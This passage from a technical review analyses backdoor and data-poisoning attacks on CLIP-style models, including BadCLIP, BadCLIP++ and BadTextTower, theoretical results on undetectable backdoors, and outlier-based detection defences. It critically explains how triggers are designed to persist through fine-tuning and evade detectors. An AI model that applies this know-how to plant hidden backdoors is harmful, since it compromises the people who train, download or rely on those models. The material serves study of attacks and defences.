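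In 2026 Liang and colleagues reported a lower ASR for BadCLIP under a linear probe on ImageNet, 76.00%, although its zero-shot ASR was the same as before, at 98.81%. They compare the linear-probe figure with that of their new attack but don't explain why it is lower than before. None of the other attacks in that comparison exceeded 1.38%.

The captions may account for part of this gap. According to the 2026 paper, nearly all the older attacks used one fixed caption, "A photo of banana", while BadCLIP used many different ones. With a fixed caption, training can move the caption's embedding instead of the photos' embeddings, which is why Carlini and Terzis varied their captions. The zero-shot classifier uses almost the same sentence as the fixed caption, so the attack would still work on it, but not on a probe. The older attacks had high zero-shot success and almost no effect on the probe,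 which fits this explanation.

Captions probably don't explain everything, because Carlini and Terzis's backdoor could fail under a probe even with varied captions. Giving the older attacks BadCLIP's captions would help to settle this, as would running the probe on a version of BadCLIP without the image part of the loss. Liang and colleagues tested such versions only in zero-shot classification.

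### BadCLIP++ and its blended captions

BadCLIP's poisoned pairs have captions that don't match their images, such as a photo of a ship with a caption about bananas. A filter that checks whether images and captions agree could catch them. In BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues keep the original caption and insert a phrase about the target at a random point, as in the made-up example "a dog a ripe banana on a beach".

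The new trigger is a black-and-white block that looks like a small piece of a QR code. It is the same size as the old patch and appears at a random position in the image. Liang and colleagues call the pattern imperceptible, but "inconspicuous" is more accurate, since people can see the block but are used to such codes on posters and packaging.

They also changed how the attacker computes the trigger. One term pulls the embeddings of all triggered images toward their average, forming a tight cluster. Another moves the centre of that cluster toward the average embedding of real banana photos, and stops once it is close enough. A text term still draws triggered images toward banana captions. Using averages should make the result steadier than in BadCLIP, which compared individual photos with one another and so depended on which photos were in the comparison.

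An attacker who also runs the training can add two more terms to the model's loss. One keeps each poisoned image close to its blended caption, and the other penalises changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary inputs. Without these terms, BadCLIP++ needs only the poisoned data and standard training.

The zero-shot results show what each change costs or gains:

| Version | Zero-shot ASR |
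|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81% |
| with blended captions | 63.22% |
| and the cluster centred on banana photos | 84.30% |
| and a tighter cluster | 91.82% |
| and a better choice of pairs to poison | 98.92% |
| and control of training | 99.99% |

Blending the captions lowered the ASR by about 36 percentage points, probably because the blended caption still describes the photo. The model can match the dog in the picture to the dog in the text and learn little about the patch. Most of the other changes make up for this drop.

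The choice of pairs contributed 7 points. The attacker looks for the 1,500 captions that, once blended, are on average closest to ordinary captions about the target. This probably favours short captions, or captions that are already about food, since the inserted phrase then dominates. If so, the poisoned photos would be less varied than a random selection, which might help a defender find them.

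With poisoned data alone, BadCLIP++ reaches an attack success rate of 98.92%, about the same as its predecessor, but with less suspicious captions. The better-known figure of 99.99% requires the attacker to control training as well. The difference between the two is small at first but grows after clean fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues also address clean fine-tuning with a theorem about the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses.

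The BadCLIP++ abstract makes the improvement look larger than it is. It reports the 99.99% together with a lead of 11.4 percentage points over earlier attacks, but that lead matches the linear-probe results on ImageNet, where BadCLIP++ reached 87.43% and BadCLIP 76.00%. In zero-shot classification, BadCLIP++ is only 1.2 points ahead of BadCLIP and 0.4 points ahead of Blended, which scored 99.62% in the 2026 comparison.

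### Other datasets and other models

Liang and colleagues also trained linear probes on smaller image collections. Where a collection lacked the target class, they counted predictions of a related group of classes instead. On CIFAR-100, which has no banana class, BadCLIP++ scored 86.63% by this measure and BadCLIP 47.67%. No other attack exceeded 5%. On CIFAR-10, BadCLIP++ scored 47.80%, but BadCLIP scored only 8.06%, less than the 23.39% of the simple BadNets patch, so BadCLIP's lead on ImageNet doesn't carry over to every task.

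On a collection of pet photos, BadCLIP++ scored 72.91%, and the other attacks scored between 55% and 71%. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the related group seems to be dogs, and 25 of the 37 breeds in the collection are dogs. A model without a backdoor would therefore put about two-thirds of the photos in that group.

One retrieval test used triggered queries on poisoned models that had been fine-tuned with CleanCLIP, a defence that trains on clean pairs. On COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos, the top result belonged to the target for 96.62% of queries with BadCLIP++, 58.90% with BadCLIP, and less than 2% with every other attack. CleanCLIP may have removed some of those other backdoors before the search, so the test doesn't show how well they transfer to retrieval without a defence.

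The experiments on other models bear more directly on data poisoning. Liang and colleagues prepared the poisoned pairs using only the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They then used the same pairs, without the special loss terms, to poison a transformer-based CLIP model and three other models that learn from images and text. The table gives the ASR under a linear probe:

| Poisoned model | Best of the older attacks | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
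|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.10% | 89.26% | 98.74% |
| ALBEF | 48.74% | 76.08% | 78.87% |
| FLAVA | 57.25% | 82.80% | 86.11% |
| UniCL | 38.16% | 72.86% | 76.92% |

An attacker evidently doesn't need to know which network the victim uses. The two attacks scored 76.00% and 87.43% on the ResNet-50 model for which the attacker had computed the triggers, and both scored higher on ViT-B/32. If the probes are comparable, either the triggers rely on something that different networks share or the transformer learns backdoors more easily.

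This is the strongest support in either paper for the claim that poisoned data is enough. But others had apparently already trained the models, so it doesn't settle what would happen in training from scratch. The introduction to BadCLIP++ also gives an average ASR above 99% across five architectures and two real-world applications, while the four results in the table average 85%.

### Printed triggers

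Most experiments paste the trigger into a digital image, but an attacker may want to put it on a real object as a sticker and have the object photographed. Liang and colleagues tried this with fruit, vegetables, household items and packaged goods, under varying light and from different angles. Sometimes other objects partly covered the trigger.

BadCLIP++ succeeded in 65.03% of cases, compared with 17.86% for the plain BadNets patch and 16.00% for TrojVQA. BadCLIP failed every time, although its digital ASR was 98.81%. Its patch probably depends on fine colour detail that printing and photography destroy, while a pattern of black and white blocks survives blurring and changes of light much better. The optimisation that helped BadCLIP under a linear probe seems to have made it fragile in the physical world.

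### Which backdoors survive reuse

In each of these studies, the researchers tested their own attack on uses of the model that they chose. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, instead re-created five published attacks, froze the poisoned models and varied only how they used them. All the models started as CLIP ViT-B/32 with OpenAI's weights, so even Carlini and Terzis's attack appears here as a backdoor added to a trained model. Most tests used CIFAR-10 with "airplane" as the target, which random guessing would pick about 10% of the time.

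They also combined encoders from different models. If the backdoor still works when a poisoned image encoder meets a clean text encoder, the image encoder must be carrying it. The results for three of the attacks were nearly identical:

| Attack | Zero-shot ASR | New classifier on image embeddings | Only the image encoder poisoned | Only the text encoder poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.98% | 9.88% |
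| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 9.94% |
| BadCLIP (2024) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% |

Training on poisoned pairs can change both encoders, but the backdoor ended up in the image encoder, as Carlini and Terzis had intended. Some models reuse only the image encoder from a CLIP model, as LLaVA does with OpenAI's. Anyone who does this with a backdoored model may also get the backdoor.

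The second column conflicts with the linear probes on ImageNet, where BadEncoder scored 1.38% and simple patches scored even lower. In this column, BadEncoder and Carlini and Terzis's attack remain almost fully effective. The smaller number of classes can't be the only reason for the difference, because BadEncoder reached just 3.98% when Liang and colleagues ran their own probe on CIFAR-10.

The models in the audit classify clean CIFAR-10 images with 97% to 98% accuracy, which suggests that Xiang and colleagues had fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 images. A backdoor probably transfers more easily when the model is poisoned with the same kind of images that the later classifier will see. The share of poisoned images may also have been higher. In any case, the near-zero results on ImageNet don't show that simple backdoors disappear whenever someone trains a new classifier.

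All three attacks scored only 0.01% in a test of image-text retrieval. Xiang and colleagues conclude that an attack that succeeds in one use may not succeed in another. The general point is reasonable, but the retrieval result is hard to interpret because their description doesn't make clear whether any test image carried the patch. In a related test, in which CLIP picks the best image for a text query, they used no trigger with these models. The COCO searches with BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ used triggered queries and often returned the target. Retrieval is therefore safe from these backdoors only as long as the attacker can't get a patched image into the system.

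### Backdoors outside the image encoder

The other attack called BadCLIP, by Bai and colleagues, targets prompt learning, a way to adapt CLIP to a new task with little training. The user freezes both encoders and learns a few vectors that replace wording such as "a photo of a". Bai and colleagues poison this learning step and leave the encoders unchanged, so the backdoor depends on the learned prompt.

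The audit confirms this dependence. Xiang and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% with the poisoned prompt and the image trigger together, but 10.02% with the prompt alone and 9.98% with the trigger alone, about what guessing would give. They also list a success rate of 100% for classifiers that reuse the image embeddings. That figure matches the result of the attack's own test, which includes the poisoned prompt, so it probably doesn't mean that the image encoder carries the backdoor. Someone who downloads only CLIP's encoders wouldn't receive this backdoor, so scanning those encoders couldn't detect it.

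An attacker can also put the trigger in the text, as Yao and colleagues' ToxicTextCLIP does by poisoning captions. The effect was weak when Xiang and colleagues used the resulting model to rank images. They tried eight variants and chose the one that did best on the attack's own measure, the share of queries with the target among the top five results. That share rose from 7.5% to 21.5%, but adding the trigger to a query made the target 5 percentage points less likely to rank first. The model had learned something from the poisoned captions, but the trigger words didn't control its text embeddings.

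Xiang and colleagues then built an attack that does control them, called BadTextTower. It is a training-control attack because the attacker changes the text encoder's weights directly. The attacker trains the encoder to treat any query about cars that contains a certain nonsense word as a query about airplanes. Further loss terms preserve how the encoder handles ordinary queries and stop the nonsense word from matching unrelated images.

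One test of the poisoned text encoder used 200 queries about cars and vehicles and 5,000 COCO images. Adding the nonsense word raised the share of queries for which an airplane image ranked first by 52.5 percentage points. In another test, CLIP chose among six pictures from a clean image generator. OpenAI's model chose the airplane in 24.8% of 500 groups when given an ordinary query, while CLIP with the poisoned text encoder chose it in every group when given a query containing the nonsense word.

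A classifier that used only the image embeddings produced the target 0.17% of the time, because the attacker had not changed the image encoder. A defender who examines only the image encoder can't find this backdoor.

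## Theoretical arguments about hiding and detecting backdoors

Liang and colleagues support BadCLIP with an argument from Bayes' rule and BadCLIP++ with a theorem about clean fine-tuning. Other researchers have proved more general results about when backdoors are detectable, though not for CLIP.

### BadCLIP's argument from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how new data should change the probability of each possible explanation. Liang and colleagues apply it to the model's weights, written here as Θ. Pre-training gives a distribution P(Θ), and the clean model is a sample from it. Training on the poisoned dataset D<sub>1</sub> then favours weights that fit that dataset:

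$$P(\Theta \mid D_1) \propto P(D_1 \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

The fit P(D<sub>1</sub> | Θ) is a product over all the pairs, and improving it means lowering the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss. Next, the defender fine-tunes on a clean dataset D<sub>2</sub>:

$$P(\Theta \mid D_2, D_1) \propto P(D_2 \mid \Theta, D_1)\,P(D_1 \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

Liang and colleagues then set the left side equal to P(Θ), which assumes that fine-tuning has fully restored the clean model, as the defender wants. Dividing both sides by P(Θ) shows that the product of the two fits must then be the same for all weights, so weights that fit the poisoned data well must fit the clean data badly. On this view, clean fine-tuning erases a backdoor only if the two datasets contradict each other.

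They draw two lessons for the attacker. One is to change the weights as little as possible, because detectors look for large differences between a poisoned model and a clean one. The other is to make the poisoned data resemble the clean data, so that fine-tuning has little to correct. The attacker can't see D<sub>2</sub>, but it probably resembles the original training data, since fine-tuning on very different data would damage the model. These lessons led to BadCLIP's trigger, which the attacker computes so that it lies near both banana captions and banana photos.

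This is a reasonable guide to designing an attack, but it doesn't prove that the attack will stay hidden. The lesson about clean data follows loosely from the algebra, but the lesson about small weight changes doesn't follow at all, because the equations don't include a detector. Someone who downloads a model often has no clean copy to compare it with. Feng and colleagues' detector instead checks how a small patch affects the embeddings, and a small change in the weights could have a large effect on them.

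Liang and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the patch fools the original model, so the weights don't need to change. An inspector would find nothing unusual in the weights. But the patch would also work on every clean copy of the model, so it would be an ordinary adversarial example, an input designed to exploit a weakness the model already has.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives defenders a guarantee by bounding the chance that its test misses an effective attack. The test uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, and compares the sets that result from two training datasets. It needs some clean data, but the minimum amount is unknown.

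### A theorem about clean fine-tuning

The theorem for BadCLIP++ compares the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. A loss's gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, a small enough training step on the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, so clean fine-tuning would slightly strengthen the backdoor.

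Liang and colleagues state their conditions using the average embeddings of real banana photos, other clean photos and triggered photos. The margin m is the distance between the averages for banana photos and other clean photos. The average for triggered photos must lie within a distance ε of the banana average.

The last condition concerns the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how small changes in the weights move the embeddings. The condition number κ of JJ<sup>T</sup> compares the directions in which the embeddings move most and least easily. It is 1 if they move equally easily in every direction. The theorem requires

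$$m > \kappa\,\varepsilon$$

and concludes that the two gradients are at most 90 degrees apart. With made-up values of 0.5 for m and 0.05 for ε, the condition holds if κ is below 10. If κ were 100, the triggered average would have to lie within 0.005 of the banana average. Liang and colleagues' three validation experiments don't measure κ, so it is hard to tell how demanding the condition is for a real CLIP model.

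The proof replaces each gradient with a simpler vector. Both vectors start at the average of other photos. The vector for the clean gradient ends at the banana average, and the one for the backdoor gradient ends at the triggered average. If these endpoints are close together compared with the margin, the vectors point in similar directions. The factor κ allows for distortion when the proof moves from embeddings to weights.

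Liang and colleagues define these vectors as gradients without deriving them from CLIP's loss, which weakens the argument. The real clean gradient depends on every pair in the batch, and most pairs are unrelated to bananas. Two supporting lemmas also rely on strong assumptions. The first shows that the triggered embeddings contract into a tight cluster, but it assumes that each embedding can move freely, whereas the attacker can change only one shared patch. The second shows that the cluster reaches the banana average, but it assumes that training can remove the gap between them.

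Liang and colleagues also measured the real gradients on 100,000 clean samples and their triggered counterparts:

| Model | Mean cosine between the gradients | Batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.0349 | 75.0% |
| BadCLIP++ after CleanCLIP | 0.0449 | 92.2% |
| BadCLIP | −0.0014 | 42.2% |
| BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | −0.0080 | 39.1% |

BadCLIP++ does better than its predecessor, but its mean cosine of 0.0349 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so the gradients are almost unrelated. The cosine was zero or negative in a quarter of its batches, and clearly negative in at least some of them, which the theorem rules out when its conditions hold. The measurements covered only cases where the triggered average was already close to the banana average. Either the margin was too small in the batches without a positive cosine, as Liang and colleagues suggest, or the simplified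 vectors don't describe the real gradients well.

### How much one step can weaken the backdoor

A second result limits how much one step of clean fine-tuning can raise the backdoor loss:

$$\Delta L_{bd} \le -\eta\,\|g_{bd}\|\,\|g_{ft}\|\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa_{bd}\,\eta^2\,\|g_{ft}\|^2$$

Here η is the step size, g<sub>bd</sub> and g<sub>ft</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the fine-tuning loss, and θ is the angle between them. The constant κ<sub>bd</sub> is an upper bound on the curvature of the backdoor loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes along the step. It is unrelated to the condition number κ.

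Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 2, their cosine is 0.1, and the curvature limit is 5. The change in the backdoor loss is then at most −0.2η + 10η², where η is the step size. This bound is zero or negative for steps up to 0.02, so the loss can't rise. At a step of 0.01, the loss must fall by at least 0.001. At 0.03, the bound is +0.003, so the loss might rise.

If the cosine is 0, which the gradient theorem allows, the first term disappears and the bound becomes 10η², which is positive for every step. The backdoor loss can then rise, although it won't necessarily do so. Guaranteeing that a backdoor persists therefore requires a positive cosine and a small enough step, not just gradients that don't oppose each other.

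Liang and colleagues estimated the greatest curvature of BadCLIP++'s backdoor loss at 160,000. If the two gradients were equally long, a cosine of 0.0349 would allow steps of up to about 0.0000004. They planted the backdoor with a learning rate of 0.000001, more than twice that limit. This comparison is rough because the curvature may be much lower along the direction of a fine-tuning step. But a well-learned backdoor probably has a small gradient, which would shrink the allowed step further.

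The bound also covers only one step, while fine-tuning takes thousands. Extending it would require the conditions to hold after every step. Liang and colleagues rely on the two extra loss terms from their training-control attack to keep the weights in a suitable region, but a defender wouldn't include those terms in fine-tuning. The version of the attack that uses only poisoned data never includes them.

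They overstate the result when they call it a bound on attack success, because it concerns loss. Suppose a model chooses between two labels for two triggered photos and gives the target label, "banana", a probability of 0.55 each time. The average loss is 0.598 and the ASR is 100%. If the probabilities change to 0.95 and 0.45, the average loss falls to 0.425, but the ASR drops to 50%.

Gradient alignment doesn't seem necessary for persistence either. BadCLIP's gradients had an average cosine of about zero, yet its ASR was 92.50% after ordinary clean fine-tuning. Something else must explain most of its persistence, perhaps that fine-tuning changes the relevant weights very little.

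### Detecting poisoned data through robust training

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study a simpler problem in which a classifier chooses between two labels. They assume that some classifier available to the learner labels everything correctly, and that the trigger never changes an image's true label. They define memorisation capacity as a classifier's spare room for memorising unusual inputs. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this capacity is above zero for the triggers the attacker may use.

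For example, suppose a linear classifier works in 100 dimensions but all the ordinary data lie in 10 of them. The attacker can put the trigger in one of the 90 unused directions and attach any label to it without changing how ordinary inputs are classified. If the ordinary data fill the whole space, a backdoor may be impossible.

In this theory, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, which supports the idea that a fixed number could be enough to backdoor CLIP. But the proof assumes a learner that fits every training example perfectly, and a CLIP model trained on noisy web data could fail to learn a few hundred unusual pairs.

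Manoj and Blum detect the poison with robust training, which aims for a classifier that labels each training image correctly under every trigger in an allowed set. Suppose the data include clean ship photos labelled "ship" and patched ship photos labelled "banana". A robust classifier must still label the clean photos "ship" when the patch is added to them. The poisoned photos look much the same, so it will probably label them "ship" too, which counts as an error because their training label is "banana". If many examples are poisoned, no classifier can meet the robustness requirement on nearly all the training images.

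Manoj and Blum proved that, with enough data, if the lowest possible robust error is high, the learner rejects the dataset as corrupted, and if it is low, the learner obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, as the theory predicts.

They also proved that filtering out enough poisoned examples and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. A method that solves one can be turned into a method that solves the other, as long as the poisoned share is at most a third in one direction and a sixth in the other. In this setting, a training method that resists backdoors without removing any data could therefore also be used to find the poisoned examples.

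The learner needs the set of possible triggers, but doesn't need to be told which one the attacker chose. It must also be able to minimise the robust error, which Manoj and Blum say may be computationally infeasible. CLIP has no fixed labels, and many web captions fit their images poorly, so its robust error would be high even without an attack.

The low poisoning rates used against CLIP also make detection difficult. The correct classifier gets only the poisoned examples wrong, so the lowest robust error can't exceed the poisoned share. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that error would be at most 0.01%, and the learner would accept the data. By the theorem, the learner would then get a robust classifier but no warning of the attack. Manoj and Blum leave open how well robust training detects backdoors in deep networks.

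### Backdoors that no efficient observer can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker in their setting is a company that trains a classifier for a client. They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

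Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that an observer can't detect just by sending inputs and reading the outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if it is, changes the classifier's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so an observer without it can't find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Studying examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the observer make new ones. However, someone who can read the weights might notice the component, since the construction does nothing to hide it.

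Their other construction hides the backdoor even from an observer who has all the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, the first layer's weights are random and training changes only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret pattern, then trains the network on the client's data as prescribed. In the version with cosine units, adding a secret vector to an input reverses the sign of every unit's output and therefore the classification. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

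Goldwasser and colleagues also show how a trainer can make a backdoor survive fine-tuning. They rebuild the network so that its gradient is zero for every loss, which means gradient descent never changes its weights. This is a much stronger guarantee than the one for BadCLIP++, but a client who tried to fine-tune the model would probably notice that the training had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors for one-layer networks can survive further training.

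In later work on deeper networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of noticing. The network's first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and its later layers must roughly preserve distances. The backdoor lets an attacker find a very different input with nearly the same output, which is different from making the model label any chosen image "banana".

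### Why poisoned training data are a different case

These proofs are most relevant to CLIP models downloaded from a stranger. An attacker could presumably add a signature check to a model before releasing it, and a defender who can only query the model would then be very unlikely to find the backdoor. The construction that hides a backdoor from someone reading the weights doesn't apply to standard CLIP, because all of CLIP's layers are trained.

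The proofs don't settle whether a defender can detect a backdoor planted through CLIP's training data. An attacker who poisons the data can't add a component to the network or choose its random starting weights. The defender may also have the poisoned pairs, whereas the training data in Goldwasser and colleagues' one-layer construction contain no poison. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their standard of undetectability, because earlier defences found statistical traces of it. They don't prove this, and a backdoor that falls short of their standard can still evade every detector a defender has.

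*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that applies more directly to poisoned data. It covers backdoors in which the secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

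Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about sequences of numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers and a learnable rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both the attacker's and the defender's models did about as well as guessing.

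A patched photo with a banana caption fits Kaneko's setting fairly well if the caption counts as its label. But the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule from examples already labelled as triggered or clean. If 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, a defender who could label the pairs correctly would already have found the attack.

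## Tests of methods that search the training data

A defender who has no labelled examples can still find some poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose outlier statistics detected the poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's patch attack almost perfectly. Liang and colleagues later reported much weaker detection of BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, but they used the filters differently, so the results are hard to compare.

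### Scoring an image by its neighbours

The defender first trains CLIP on the suspect data, which plants the backdoor in the model. The defender then computes an embedding for each training image and compares it with the embeddings of the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. A clean photo usually has similar photos nearby. The patch dominates a patched photo's embedding, and few other images in the batch have the patch, so the photo tends to have fewer close neighbors.

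The simplest measure of emptiness is the k-distance d<sub>k</sub>(q), the distance from a point q to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. The drawback is that unusual clean photos also have large k-distances. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by dividing the point's k-distance by that of each of its k nearest neighbours, N<sub>k</sub>(q), and averaging the ratios:

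$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A point whose surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours' scores about 1, and an isolated point scores higher. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}$$

The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around the neighbour, which describes how fast the number of points grows as the search radius widens. If the points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the count and the LID is 1. If they lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the count and the LID is 2. SLOF is DAO with every exponent set to 1.

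In a made-up example with k = 2, a patched photo has neighbours at distances of 0.5 and 0.6, so its k-distance is 0.6. The neighbours' own k-distances are 0.2 and 0.3. Dividing 0.6 by each gives ratios of 3 and 2, and their mean is the photo's SLOF, 2.5. If the LID around both neighbours is 2, each ratio is squared before averaging, so the DAO score is (9 + 4)/2, or 6.5. A clean photo with a k-distance of 0.24, whose neighbours have the same k-distances and LID, has ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, so its SLOF is 1.0 and its DAO score is 1.04. The defender ranks all the pairs by score and removes those with the highest scores.

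### Why rare poison stands out

Huang and colleagues explain the method with a batch of 1,024 images. If one of them is a patched photo and the poisoning rate is 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that the other 1,023 are all clean. On average, the batch would contain 0.1 other patched photos at that rate, 3 at BadCLIP's rate of 0.3%, and 102 at 10%. At the two lower rates, there are so few that the patched photo's sixteenth-nearest neighbour has to be an image without the patch, which is probably far away.

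The detection experiments used batches of 2,048, which doubles these numbers. By this argument, a k of 16 should start to fail at a poisoning rate of about 1%, where a patched photo has about 20 others in its batch, enough to fill all 16 places. The AUCs for the patch attack show that it held up for longer:

| Poisoning rate | Other patched photos expected in the batch | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
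|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.87% | 99.66% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% | 64.88% |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

Huang and colleagues say their method withstands poisoning rates of up to 10%. For SLOF and DAO, that is true only with the larger k. There are only 205 other patched photos, so a neighbourhood of 256 must include unpatched ones.

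The made-up example shows why SLOF fell so much further than the k-distance. If the patched photo's two neighbours are also patched and have k-distances of 0.6, both ratios are 1 and SLOF scores the photo as normal. Its k-distance is still 0.6, well above the clean photo's 0.24.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because detection was nearly perfect at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Even with 102 others in the batch, patched photos had larger k-distances than clean ones. This is surprising because Carlini and Terzis measured an average similarity of 0.78 between patched photos, which should give a group of 100 small k-distances. SLOF's success at 5% is even more surprising, because it requires neighbours in denser regions. Some of those neighbours may have been the poisoned captions, which probably lie close together because they follow a limited set of templates, but Huang and colleagues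 don't test this.

When LID itself was used as the detection score, its AUC fell from 99.29% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% to 0.29% at 1%. An AUC near zero means the score separates poisoned and clean pairs almost perfectly but ranks them the wrong way round. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs would have worked very well at 1% and very badly at 0.01%, so a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell which end of the ranking to remove.

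### Results by trigger and encoder

The main experiments covered ten attacks on each of two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, with poisoning rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. Huang and colleagues compared the outlier statistics with three methods designed to find backdoors.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) comes from work on ordinary classifiers, which often learn poisoned examples unusually fast. It flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output as the whole image, and uses the size of that part as its score. SafeCLIP's built-in filter divides the training pairs into safe and risky ones after a short warm-up.

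The table gives the AUCs for four of the attacks. The "Blended" attack mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image. In the clean-label attack, the attacker puts the patch only on images whose captions mention bananas and does not change the captions. The last attack combines three triggers, each with its own target.

| Encoder | Attack | ASR | DAO | k-distance | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP's filter | ABL |
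|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch | 100% | 99.86% | 99.75% | 97.17% | 83.42% | 27.86% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended | 75.9% | 99.88% | 99.82% | 99.64% | 57.01% | 60.07% |
| ResNet-50 | Clean-label | 95.0% | 97.06% | 96.75% | 48.68% | 46.93% | 63.50% |
| ResNet-50 | Several targets | 74.7% | 98.76% | 98.50% | 95.33% | 78.10% | 53.24% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch | 99.8% | 95.27% | 98.48% | 8.40% | 85.88% | 29.19% |
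| ViT-B/16 | Blended | 95.8% | 84.50% | 99.68% | 96.36% | 47.57% | 65.43% |
| ViT-B/16 | Clean-label | 19.0% | 70.82% | 69.22% | 50.30% | 44.24% | 57.78% |
| ViT-B/16 | Several targets | 36.2% | 86.81% | 78.28% | 51.70% | 79.64% | 30.29% |

On ResNet-50, DAO scored above 97% against every attack. The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect, probably because its images do show bananas and so have other banana photos as neighbours.

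On ViT-B/16, detection was weakest for the clean-label attack and the attack with several targets, which had ASRs of only 19.0% and 36.2%. These low scores are less of a concern because a backdoor that the model has barely learned probably leaves little trace in the embeddings. The Blended attack is a more serious problem for DAO, which scored 84.50% although the attack almost always worked. The simpler k-distance scored 99.68% on Blended and also beat DAO on the other two single-trigger attacks with an ASR above 80% on this encoder.

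The false alarm rate differs more between encoders than the AUC does. To catch 95% of the poisoned pairs in the patch attack, a defender using DAO has to flag 0.28% of the clean pairs with ResNet-50 but 30.33% with ViT-B/16, even though the AUC with ViT-B/16 is still 95.27%. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data even if the final model will have a different encoder. This is sensible because the defender chooses the network, but it works only for backdoors that ResNet-50 also learns.

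As with LID, whether a high or low Cognitive Distillation score indicates poisoning can vary. In ordinary classifiers, the trigger alone is usually enough to give the same output as the whole poisoned image, so a small score is suspicious. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in CLIP and treated large scores as suspicious instead. With the patch trigger on ViT-B/16, this reversed rule gave an AUC of 8.40%, so the original rule would have given 91.60%. They could tell which direction worked because they had planted the poison themselves.

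ABL did worse than random guessing at detecting pairs poisoned with the patch. Its AUC was 27.86%, which means that the poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than the clean ones. The poisoned captions didn't fit their photos, and the model may not have learned the patch yet, since the score covers only the first 10 of 30 passes. A pair's loss in CLIP also depends on the other pairs in its batch, which adds noise.

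The results mostly held on larger datasets with ResNet-50. DAO's AUC for the patch was 99.54% on Conceptual 12M and 93.75% on RedCaps. For the clean-label attack, the AUC was lower, at 89.66% and 89.07% respectively, although the ASR was above 90% on both datasets.

### Removing the flagged pairs

A defender doesn't know how many pairs are poisoned, so they have to guess how many to remove. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model on the rest. In the patch attack, 230 of their 2.3 million pairs were poisoned. They removed 230,000 pairs, so at least 99.9% of the removed pairs were not poisoned.

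Even so, the defence worked well against most attacks:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Clean-label | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Nashville photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
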